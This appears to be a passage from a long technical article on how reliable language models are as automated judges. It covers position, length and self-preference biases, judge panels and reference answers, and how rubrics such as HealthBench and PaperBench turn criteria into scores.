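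The team scored 40 transcripts covering 12 kinds of conduct by hand, then compared those scores with the scores from 11 model judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93, so the order of those two judges is uncertain. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes, which probably favoured them.

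A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with people's and still give the wrong headline percentage. If a judge scored three transcripts 5, 6 and 7 where people gave 7, 8 and 9, the share at or above a cut-off of 7 would be 33% instead of 100%. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Claude Opus 4.1 and the human graders agreed best on the low and high groups, which suggests the judge is more reliable on flagrant cases than on transcripts near the cut-off.

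Agreement can also vary widely between criteria within one test. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examines replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Three judges voted on each criterion, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus. Kappa was 0.97 for whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 for whether it embellished the user's delusion.

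## Which systematic errors do model judges make, and what reduces them?

Agreement rates measure how often a model judge is wrong, but not whether its errors consistently help one model. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but systematic ones, such as a preference for long answers or for the judge's own writing, can put the wrong model first however many answers the judge grades. Researchers usually look for systematic errors by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict and checking whether it does.

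### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the output shown in a particular position. Evaluators can test for it by showing the judge the same two outputs in both orders, as in MT-Bench. If the judge picks whichever output came first both times, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, and the evaluator knows this without asking an expert which output is better.

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two measures based on this test. Position consistency is how often the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and preference fairness is how far its picks lean towards one position. Shi and colleagues (2025) studied 15 judges on about 150,000 comparisons. According to *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), they found that the bias varied considerably between judges and tasks and depended strongly on how much the two answers differed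 in quality.

Later results fit that pattern. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 32% of verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% from the MiniMax M2 models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs for three small judges.

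Reversals are also common when the answers are hard to tell apart. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. The summaries of each article were about the same length, and the judges had to name a winner. The reversal rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

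The position a judge favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and leaned towards the second when the article came last. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and apply the same correction to every prompt.

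Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible after measuring it at 0.04 or less in five judges. But the test paired identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could call them equal. The score was also the share of verdicts for the first position minus the share for the second, which lets opposite errors cancel out. A judge could do well on this test and still reverse many verdicts when the answer order is swapped, if it has to choose between different answers of similar quality.

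Order swapping is also the usual remedy. Judging each pair in both orders and recording reversals as ties stops either model from gaining through its position, but doubles the number of judgements. It can also leave many pairs without a winner. If a judge reverses itself on 53 of 100 pairs, only 47 still have one. Randomising the order once for each pair needs only one judgement per pair. The bias then averages out over many pairs, but each verdict is as unreliable as before.

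Zarei and colleagues instead tried to prevent the reversals by letting the judge answer "equal" and having it reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations. This doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate, because a judge that called every pair equal would also give the same verdict in both orders.

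### Length and formatting

Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers regardless of their quality. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded answers with repetitive lists and found that every judge they tested sometimes preferred the padded version, though GPT-4 did so much less often. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Their method, length-controlled AlpacaEval, fits a regression to the judge's verdicts with the difference in length as one term. Setting that term to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Like Arena's style control, this method can't separate padding from useful detail.

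More recent judges differ in whether they favor longer answers. Soumik built 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge would declare a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five judges nearly always chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete, so GPT-4o and Claude were not just rewarding brevity.

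Yang, Hou and Yang added a fixed piece of harmless padding to answers. Their measure of bias towards the padded version was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict in all 21 judges. That is surprisingly low, since even a fair judge would show some correlation if better answers tended to be longer. I would therefore put more weight on tests that change length deliberately.

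When the task allows it, fixing the length in advance is the cleanest remedy. In the study of news summaries, the longer summary at first won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Some of those wins may have been deserved, because a longer summary can cover more of the article. Zarei and colleagues then set a target of a tenth of the article's length and had each model rewrite its summary until a program confirmed it was within 10% of the target. After this change, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and winners averaged only about one word longer than losers.

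Formatting can have a larger effect than length. Soumik also showed judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Four of the five judges favoured the formatted version by 0.40 to 0.76 on the same scale, and GPT-4o favoured it by 0.10. On a small sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, well below the 73% to 97% for those four judges. An evaluator can remove the formatting from both answers before judging, unless they also want to grade layout.

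### When a model judges its own answers

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they are good, so measuring the bias requires outside evidence of their quality. Zheng and colleagues looked for this bias in 2023 but had too little data to tell whether it existed.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, got the outside evidence from tasks that a program can check. Twelve models followed exact instructions, such as "no commas", from a benchmark called IFEval, and solved programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The same models then judged whether each answer met each requirement. For a judge J and a model G, let O(J, G) be the share of G's failures that J wrongly marks as passes. The measure of self-preference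 is

ratio = O(J, J) / (average of O(J, G) over models G from unrelated families).

A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient towards everyone has a ratio of 1. These are the ratios for six of the judges, including their results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations:

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
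|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |

Self-preference therefore persists even when the criteria are objective. The evidence is stronger for code than for IFEval, where 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1 but only two were clearly so. GPT-5's ratio there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 2.53.

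GPT-5 judged 97% of the code requirements correctly, so its ratio of 20 on code is less alarming than it looks. The ratio between two rare errors can be large even when the difference between their rates is small. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' has a ratio of 20, but it would distort a leaderboard less than a judge that wrongly passes 60% and 50%, which has a ratio of only 1.2.

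Pombal and colleagues checked whether strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot. They grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero only in the group that was easiest to grade, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result. A more specific blind spot might explain it. A model that misreads a problem while writing a program could misread it the same way while judging one, which would inflate its score just as much.

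Another common explanation, given in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), is that models give higher marks to text they find predictable, and they find their own text predictable. Pombal and colleagues tested this on nine open models. Among the most predictable answers, the judges' ratio on code was still 1.48. Whether the judge recognised its own work made more difference, with a ratio of 1.88 for answers it identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

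Recognition may also explain why the bias on IFEval was considerably worse when judges compared two answers than when they graded one at a time. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can recognize its own answer more easily when another model's is next to it. Choosing the better of two answers may be easier than scoring each one, but pairwise grading is a poor format when one of the answers is the judge's own.

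HealthBench's criteria include matters of opinion such as tone, so no program can supply the right verdicts. Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority vote of five judges as the reference and subtracted each judge's average leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. Six other judges, including two from the same family, also overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points, so not all of the 10.9 points are due to self-preference.

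Some of GPT-5's extra credit may be deserved, if it detected merits that the five judges missed. But one of those judges came from the same model family as GPT-5, which would hide part of the bias. Without that judge, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to about 1.67.

### Are more capable models fairer?

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much model judges favor their own answers. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models scored the answers out of ten. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points. They then calculated how often each model chose its own answer over an equally good one, whichever came first, and subtracted how often it chose a pre-selected answer when both answers came from other models.

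LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of the equal pairs, against a baseline of 43%, so its bias was +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative bias, −0.23, because it chose its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Thirteen of the 20 models were good at recognising a clearly better answer. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavoured them by more than 0.08, and three did neither.

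Subtracting the baseline only partly removes general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes them. When both answers come from other models, a preference for length helps the pre-selected answer as often as it hurts it. But if the judge's own answers are unusually long, the preference nearly always helps them. A high score could therefore mean that a judge favors its own style, whichever model wrote the answer. The study is still a good reason to test a judge for self-preference instead of assuming that a stronger model will be unbiased.

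The study also tested a remedy on four of the most biased models. Each model chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the winner. This cut their bias by 31.5% on average, but more than half of that improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on its output, a bias researchers call preference leakage. Developers often train new models on text produced by stronger ones. If a stronger model later acts as the judge, it may reward its own habits in the new model's answers. Tech Times lists three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data that can cause this: they may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or they may belong to the same family. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2025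 paper in which Li and colleagues found that judges can show this bias.

A direct test would train two copies of one model on text from two different teacher models and check whether each teacher prefers its own student. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models, whose developers rarely disclose where their training data came from, but they can test whether a judge favours related models. On code, GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 8.95 towards GPT-5, higher than its ratio towards itself. Shared training data might explain this, but so might both models misinterpreting the problems in the same way.

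Using judges from several model families is safer than using one judge from a family unrelated to the models under test, because training data can create hidden relationships between families. Publishing each judge's scores separately lets readers see whether a model's rank depends on one particular judge.

### Judging without an answer key

Suppose the judge has no reference answer for what the sea wall will cost. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes that the judge then has to solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the one it is grading. In a simple version, the judge solves a question correctly with probability c and accepts only answers that match its own, so it accepts right answers with probability c. If there are k possible answers and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, it accepts a given wrong answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). With four options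 and c = 0.6, it accepts 60% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones.

With free text, k is enormous, so such a judge would reject many right answers and accept almost no wrong ones. Real judges often err in the other direction. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human annotations. Judges probably accept a wrong answer because it looks plausible, or because they would have made the same mistake.

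Model judges are less reliable on questions they can't answer themselves. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), experts marked 1,200 answers, mostly to questions on business and finance, as correct or incorrect. The judges had also answered the questions, which showed which ones each judge could solve. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference for choosing between two responses, its agreement with the experts (measured by kappa) fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on the questions it couldn't answer.

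*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar failure on 4,530 answers about a type of solar cell. Without the answer key, two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator can screen for this problem by having the judge answer the questions first and distrusting its verdicts on those it gets wrong.

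### When a reference helps

Giving a model judge a reference answer written by an expert prevents many of its errors. Krumdick and colleagues found that such references improved every judge they tested, and that the small Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

However, the reference has to be correct. MT-Bench included reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these 40 references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. In another test, on questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong reference.

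An incomplete reference answer makes a judge too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. On 26 answers that people considered right but that counted as wrong under the references, judges given only the references averaged about 0.3 out of 1. Judges given retrieved facts instead averaged 0.65 to 0.78.

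For a reference to help, the question also needs a single right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference is harmful when it is only one of many acceptable outputs. An expert's briefing on the sea wall would therefore be a good reference for checking the wall's cost, but a poor one for judging how an answer organises its argument.

### Panels of judges

Because one judge can be wrong or biased, an evaluator might ask several and take the majority verdict. As with human raters, this works well if the judges' errors are independent, but it doesn't help when a misleading answer fools all of them.

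Yang, Hou and Yang measured this with a correlation ρ between the judges' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges are always right or wrong together. They treat the chance that a judge is right as varying from question to question, according to a beta distribution with the parameters

α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

and p is a single judge's accuracy. If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.7, the majority of five judges is right 80.7% of the time, far below the 94% that independent errors would give.

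The correlations they found were about that high or higher. On LLMBar, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 when they sampled the same MiniMax model several times, and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. One vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, the majority of three 47.5% and the majority of five 48.2%. The formula predicted the accuracy of such juries to within 2 percentage points. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

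*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median verdict of three different models never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. The comparison favours the single judge, because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results. Still, adding two weaker judges to a good one can make the verdicts worse.

Panels are more useful against self-preference, because judges from other families can outvote the one that wrote the answer. Pombal and colleagues used a panel of judges from five families to reduce the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18. Some bias remained, partly because the judges tended to pass the same faulty answers. The panel had no clear effect on IFEval, where the ratios were already closer to 1.

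### Reasoning first, and newer judges

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict often improves its accuracy, as it did for o3-mini on JudgeBench. Soumik found that this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 7.3 percentage points, and that adding order swapping and a rubric brought the gain to 11.5 points. The same combination raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 7.5 points to 71.0%, slightly above Claude's 69.5%, at about a fifteenth of the cost. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the improvement may come from order swapping, because it records more ties and people had called many of these pairs ties.

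There is little sign that reasoning reduces a judge's self-preference. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it sometimes slightly increased it. With more reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 92% of IFEval requirements correctly instead of 84%, but Pombal and colleagues found that its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The ratio can also rise because a judge gets better at catching other models' failures, without becoming more lenient towards its own.

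Some newer judges, called decision models, skip the reasoning and are built to return a verdict quickly and cheaply. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), 11 of 14 such models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench when they had a reference, statistically level with Claude Opus. However, they may not correct the errors of ordinary judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that, on HealthBench, three ordinary judges repeated 56% of one decision model's errors, about twice the rate expected if the errors were independent. *FairJudge* trains a judge on examples with irrelevant changes so that it learns to ignore them, and rewards it for giving consistent verdicts in pointwise and pairwise grading.

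A newer or larger version of a judge is not necessarily better either. Yang, Hou and Yang tested six upgrades, each from one model to the next in its series, on three datasets. Only two of the 18 tests showed a clear gain, both when Qwen3-4B replaced Qwen3-1.7B. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar but fell from 78% to 77% on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons.

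Sometimes the provider, not the evaluator, changes the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that judges differed greatly in severity and that providers changed models without notice and withdrew one mid-study. If the evaluated model's score rises from 70 to 74 after such a change, the new judge may just be more lenient. Evaluators can check for this by keeping a fixed set of old answers and regrading them with each new judge.

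## How do rubrics produce a score, and what do they miss?

A judge that gives one overall verdict has to decide both what matters in an answer and how good the answer is. With a rubric, experts decide what matters in advance by choosing the criteria and the points for each, so the judge only has to check whether the answer meets each criterion. This makes scores easier to inspect and often more consistent. But the total measures quality only if the experts chose the right criteria, weighted them sensibly, and were right to assume that the points can be added up.

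### From criteria to points

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types. Holistic rubrics give one overall mark, analytic rubrics mark qualities such as clarity separately, and atomic rubrics consist of yes-or-no items. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses atomic rubrics. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. According to *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), 262 doctors from 60 countries helped develop it.

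Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another takes away 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program calculates

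score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points).

A negative criterion counts as met when the answer contains the fault. Suppose a parent asks whether a child with a cold needs antibiotics, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that antibiotics do not treat colds | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Lists symptoms that need a doctor | +5 | Yes | 5 |
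| Asks how old the child is | +5 | No | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer earns 7 of the 20 available points, or 35%. If the deductions exceed the credits, the grading software that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe in *Autorubric* sets the score to zero.

Other formulas give credit for avoiding faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) adds the points for every avoided fault to the answer's total and the points for every possible fault to the maximum. With this formula, the answer about the cold would score 15/28, or 54%. A blank answer would score 8/28, or 29%, instead of the zero it gets from the first formula. Percentages from two rubrics are therefore hard to compare even when the criteria are similar.

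### Trees of criteria and half marks

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can repeat the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code itself. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its original authors. Each rubric is a tree whose top item is that the model has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Each item splits into smaller ones until a specialist could check a single item in under 15 minutes. Together, the 20 trees end in 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. Each higher item's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, up to the top item.

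Organizing a rubric as a tree keeps a topic from gaining weight just because it has more criteria. For example, the main result might have 75% of the weight and three criteria, while the set-up has 25% and 50 criteria. If criteria within each branch are weighted equally, each one on the main result is worth 25% of the score and each one on the set-up is worth 0.5%. In a flat list with equal points for each criterion, the set-up would account for 94% of the score.

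*ResearchRubrics* uses flat lists of criteria to grade research reports on subjects from business planning to history. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that its 101 requests and 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours of work, or over an hour per criterion. One person drafted each request and rubric, a second returned them for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. All three were skilled at designing such tasks and chose subjects they knew, but were not necessarily specialists in them.

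The benchmark also allows half marks. In one example, a report on social media can earn 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for discussing regulation, and can lose 4 for sweeping claims without citations. With half marks, a report that meets the first criterion, misses the second and partly commits the fault gets 5 − 2 = 3 out of 8 positive points, or 38%. Under yes-or-no grading, the partial fault counts as absent, so the same report gets 5 points, or 63%.

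### How accurate are the judges?

OpenAI chose GPT-4.1 to apply the HealthBench criteria after comparing its verdicts with doctors'. Agnoli and colleagues repeated that comparison on 3,000 examples using macro-F1, which calculates F1 separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the doctors, who scored 0.681 against each other. GPT-4.1 therefore does about as well as another doctor would, but both scores are far below 1, so many individual verdicts are open to dispute. Some errors are also systematic, such as the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues measured on HealthBench.

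PaperBench's judge did better. Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared several models' grades with their own. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 for about $66 per attempt, and the larger o1 reached 0.84 for $830. Random verdicts scored 0.49. Human grading took tens of hours per paper, so a model judge is nearly necessary, although Starace and colleagues say it is still less accurate than an expert.

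ResearchRubrics, by Sharma and colleagues, compares model judges with human evaluators while varying whether the rubric allows half marks and how detailed its criteria are. From the results, it recommends ways of writing criteria that improve agreement between the two.

Judges also differ in strictness. On *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a judge aligned with doctors' verdicts. This was true for every tested model, and the two judges ranked some models differently. Rao and Callison-Burch graded three research systems on 65 questions about AI, using 931 criteria in total. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Gemini's system led OpenAI's by 69% to 62%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, it led by 81% to 77%, a gap that chance could explain. Changing the judge raised the score of OpenAI's system by 15 points, about twice the 7-point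 lead that Gemini's system had under Claude.

### Where models stand

On the original HealthBench, OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3, both now old models. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, focuses on harder cases. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists GPT-5.4 at 48.1 and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a medical product built on that model, at 59.0. Doctors answering questions in their own specialty, with internet access and no time limit, scored 43.7. In July 2026, LLM Reference listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5.

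A specialist may leave out points that seem unnecessary, and the rubric gives no credit for knowing what to omit. The doctors' score therefore does not mean that their advice was wrong more than half of the time. Wizwand notes that OpenAI deliberately included many cases that its own recent models found difficult. This probably lowers those models' scores relative to everyone else's.

Published scores also depend on adjustments, such as the correction for answer length that OpenAI now applies. According to LLM Reference, this correction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 31.1 to 33.1 on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original benchmark. The site also warns that OpenAI's scores on the Professional version are not comparable with Anthropic's published HealthBench scores.

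PaperBench's published results date from April 2025, and ResearchRubrics tested systems from 2025, so neither set of results is strong evidence about current models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in PaperBench's main test, at 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates reached 41.4% after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts, while o1 reached 26.6%. On ResearchRubrics, the best systems met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed unstated parts of the request or reasoned poorly about what they had found.

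### Damaging answers on purpose

One way to test a rubric is to make an answer worse and see whether its score falls. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this in *RubricRobustness* on HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general requests. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences, or added irrelevant ones, and increased the share of sentences affected.

Reversing sentences lowered the score sharply, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the score and the share of sentences reversed both run from 0 to 1, reversing a tenth of the sentences would lower the score by about 4 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 6 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of sentences before the score fell by 25%. The plain-language summary of *RubricRobustness* calls this a blind spot.

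The scoring formula explains much of it. If someone adds ten paragraphs about the history of aspirin to the answer about the child's cold, the answer still meets the same criteria and scores 7/20. Only a criterion about relevance or length would lower the score, and only if the judge applied it properly. Rao and Callison-Burch gave one judge such a criterion and tested it on 100 artificial conversations. The judge identified 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

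Nobody has established how much a given amount of padding should lower a score, though. A parent can skip an irrelevant paragraph but may act on a false one, so it is reasonable to penalize padding less than false claims. The results are more worrying for a long document such as Ana Reyes's briefing, where filler could hide the recommendation.

### Faulty criteria and backward weights

Even a perfect judge can't repair a bad rubric. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, sort the ways a rubric can fail into nine types, a scheme they call RIFT. The examples here are invented for Reyes's briefing:

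| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Is well written" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Matches the town's accounts", when the judge doesn't have the accounts |
| Several requirements in one | "Gives the total cost and explains how to finance it" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about maintenance costs |
| Misalignment | "Describes the history of sea walls" |
| Rigidity | "Recommends a concrete wall", when other designs could be as good |
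| Redundancy | "States the cost" and "Says what the wall will cost" |
| Hackability | "Mentions flood risk at least three times" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 10 points for layout and 3 for the correct cost |

To study the last fault, Aich and colleagues asked a panel of five which criteria were essential to each task. If n of N members call a criterion essential, its content validity ratio is (n − N/2)/(N/2), which ranges from −1 to 1. Four votes out of five give 0.6. They then checked whether criteria with higher ratios also carried more points. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points.

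However, the panel consisted of five expert characters that GPT-5.5 invented for each task and then played, so the finding means that a model and the human authors disagreed about importance, and either could be right. If weights and importance were unrelated, about half of the rubrics would tend to give more weight to less important criteria by chance. Most of these authors did better than that, even by the model's standard.

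Another of their measures is the highest score an answer can get while failing exactly one essential criterion. Once someone has decided which criteria are essential, this measure requires less trust in the panel. For the briefing that meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria but gets the recommendation wrong, it is 95%.

Aich and colleagues also deliberately damaged 60 good rubrics and tested two ways of identifying the type of fault. A statistical program that used 17 measurements of each rubric was right 75.0% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time. The program had an advantage because its measurements compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged original, which the model was not given. The model correctly judged only 18% of the undamaged rubrics to be sound, so asking a model to find faults in a rubric is likely to produce many false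 alarms.

### Can a model write the rubric?

Experts need a lot of time to write criteria, so many evaluators would like a model to do it. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost when a model writes them. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference, and people wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request. The writers did not see the answers, so they could not tailor the criteria to the preferred answer. Their criteria also did not start from a reference answer, unlike the scoring points of Yu and colleagues.

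Most judges without a rubric chose the preferred answer 40% to 47% of the time. Systems that wrote their own rubric before judging reached about 58%. Human rubrics raised accuracy by a further 27 points, and having models write more criteria barely narrowed that gap.

The models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria but often missed unstated needs. For example, a walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither. A model might also leave out the criterion that a briefing for an accountant must explain engineering terms.

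The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, since Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Such pairs also explain how judges without a rubric could do worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Still, the comparison isolates the quality of the criteria well, because the same judges applied both kinds of criteria.

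Reusing human-written criteria is a compromise that takes less expert work than writing new ones for each question. Yang and colleagues grouped similar HealthBench criteria and condensed them into 29 general ones, such as a ban on inventing facts about the patient. A model then selects the ones that suit each conversation. However, a general criterion can't specify the drug or dose that a good answer should mention.

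### Verdicts that the criteria do not explain

Some benchmarks have the judge score several qualities and then give its own overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether such verdicts follow from the stated criteria. The judges compared answers to the ArenaHard requests on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then chose a winner. The researchers used a regression to predict the overall verdict from the five scores. If the judge combined the scores consistently, the prediction should be nearly perfect.

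The criteria often explained the verdicts poorly. They left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. For the last two, more of the variation was unexplained when their reasoning mode was off. A reader who sees the five criteria listed beside such a benchmark would misunderstand what decides its ranking.

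Some of the unexplained part may come from judges following the prompt, though Feuer and colleagues treat it as a failure to follow the rubric. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject. A judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics and style more weight in poetry would be following instructions, but a regression with one fixed set of weights couldn't fully predict its verdicts. The study also covered just one benchmark, and its judges are now old.

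The five scores also moved together, with correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. A halo effect, in which an overall impression influences each separate score, is a more likely explanation than better models being better at everything, because completeness and conciseness often conflict. The human raters studied by Hosking and colleagues seemed to show the same effect.

HealthBench avoids unexplained verdicts by having a program add up the points. The scores can still reflect a halo effect, because a judge that favors an answer overall may mark doubtful criteria as met. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend sending the judge a separate request for each criterion. When Feuer and colleagues tried this, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of models stayed the same.

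### Why quality may not be a sum

When a rubric adds up points, meeting a criterion adds the same number whatever else the answer contains. In the rubric about the child's cold, an answer that meets all three positive criteria but recommends aspirin scores 12/20. A safe answer that only explains why antibiotics won't help scores 10/20, though most parents would be better off with it.

Changing the weights can fix one such case but not the general problem. Suppose the correct recommendation earns a share w of the points in a rubric for Reyes's briefing. A briefing that meets every criterion except that one scores 1 − w, and a briefing with only the correct recommendation scores w. The two scores add up to 100%, so at least one of these bad briefings gets 50% or more.

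A rule that sets the whole score to zero when the recommendation is wrong solves this, because w can then be small. Artificial Analysis uses such rules for some tests in its index. But a single mistake by the judge can then reduce a good score to zero. If the judge wrongly fails a sound recommendation 10% of the time, one in ten excellent briefings gets zero.

Rubrics can also miss problems in how the parts of an answer relate to each other. A briefing can meet separate criteria on the wall's lifetime and its cost even if pages two and seven contradict each other. An expert could add a criterion about consistency, but can't foresee every way the parts of a long document might fail to fit together.

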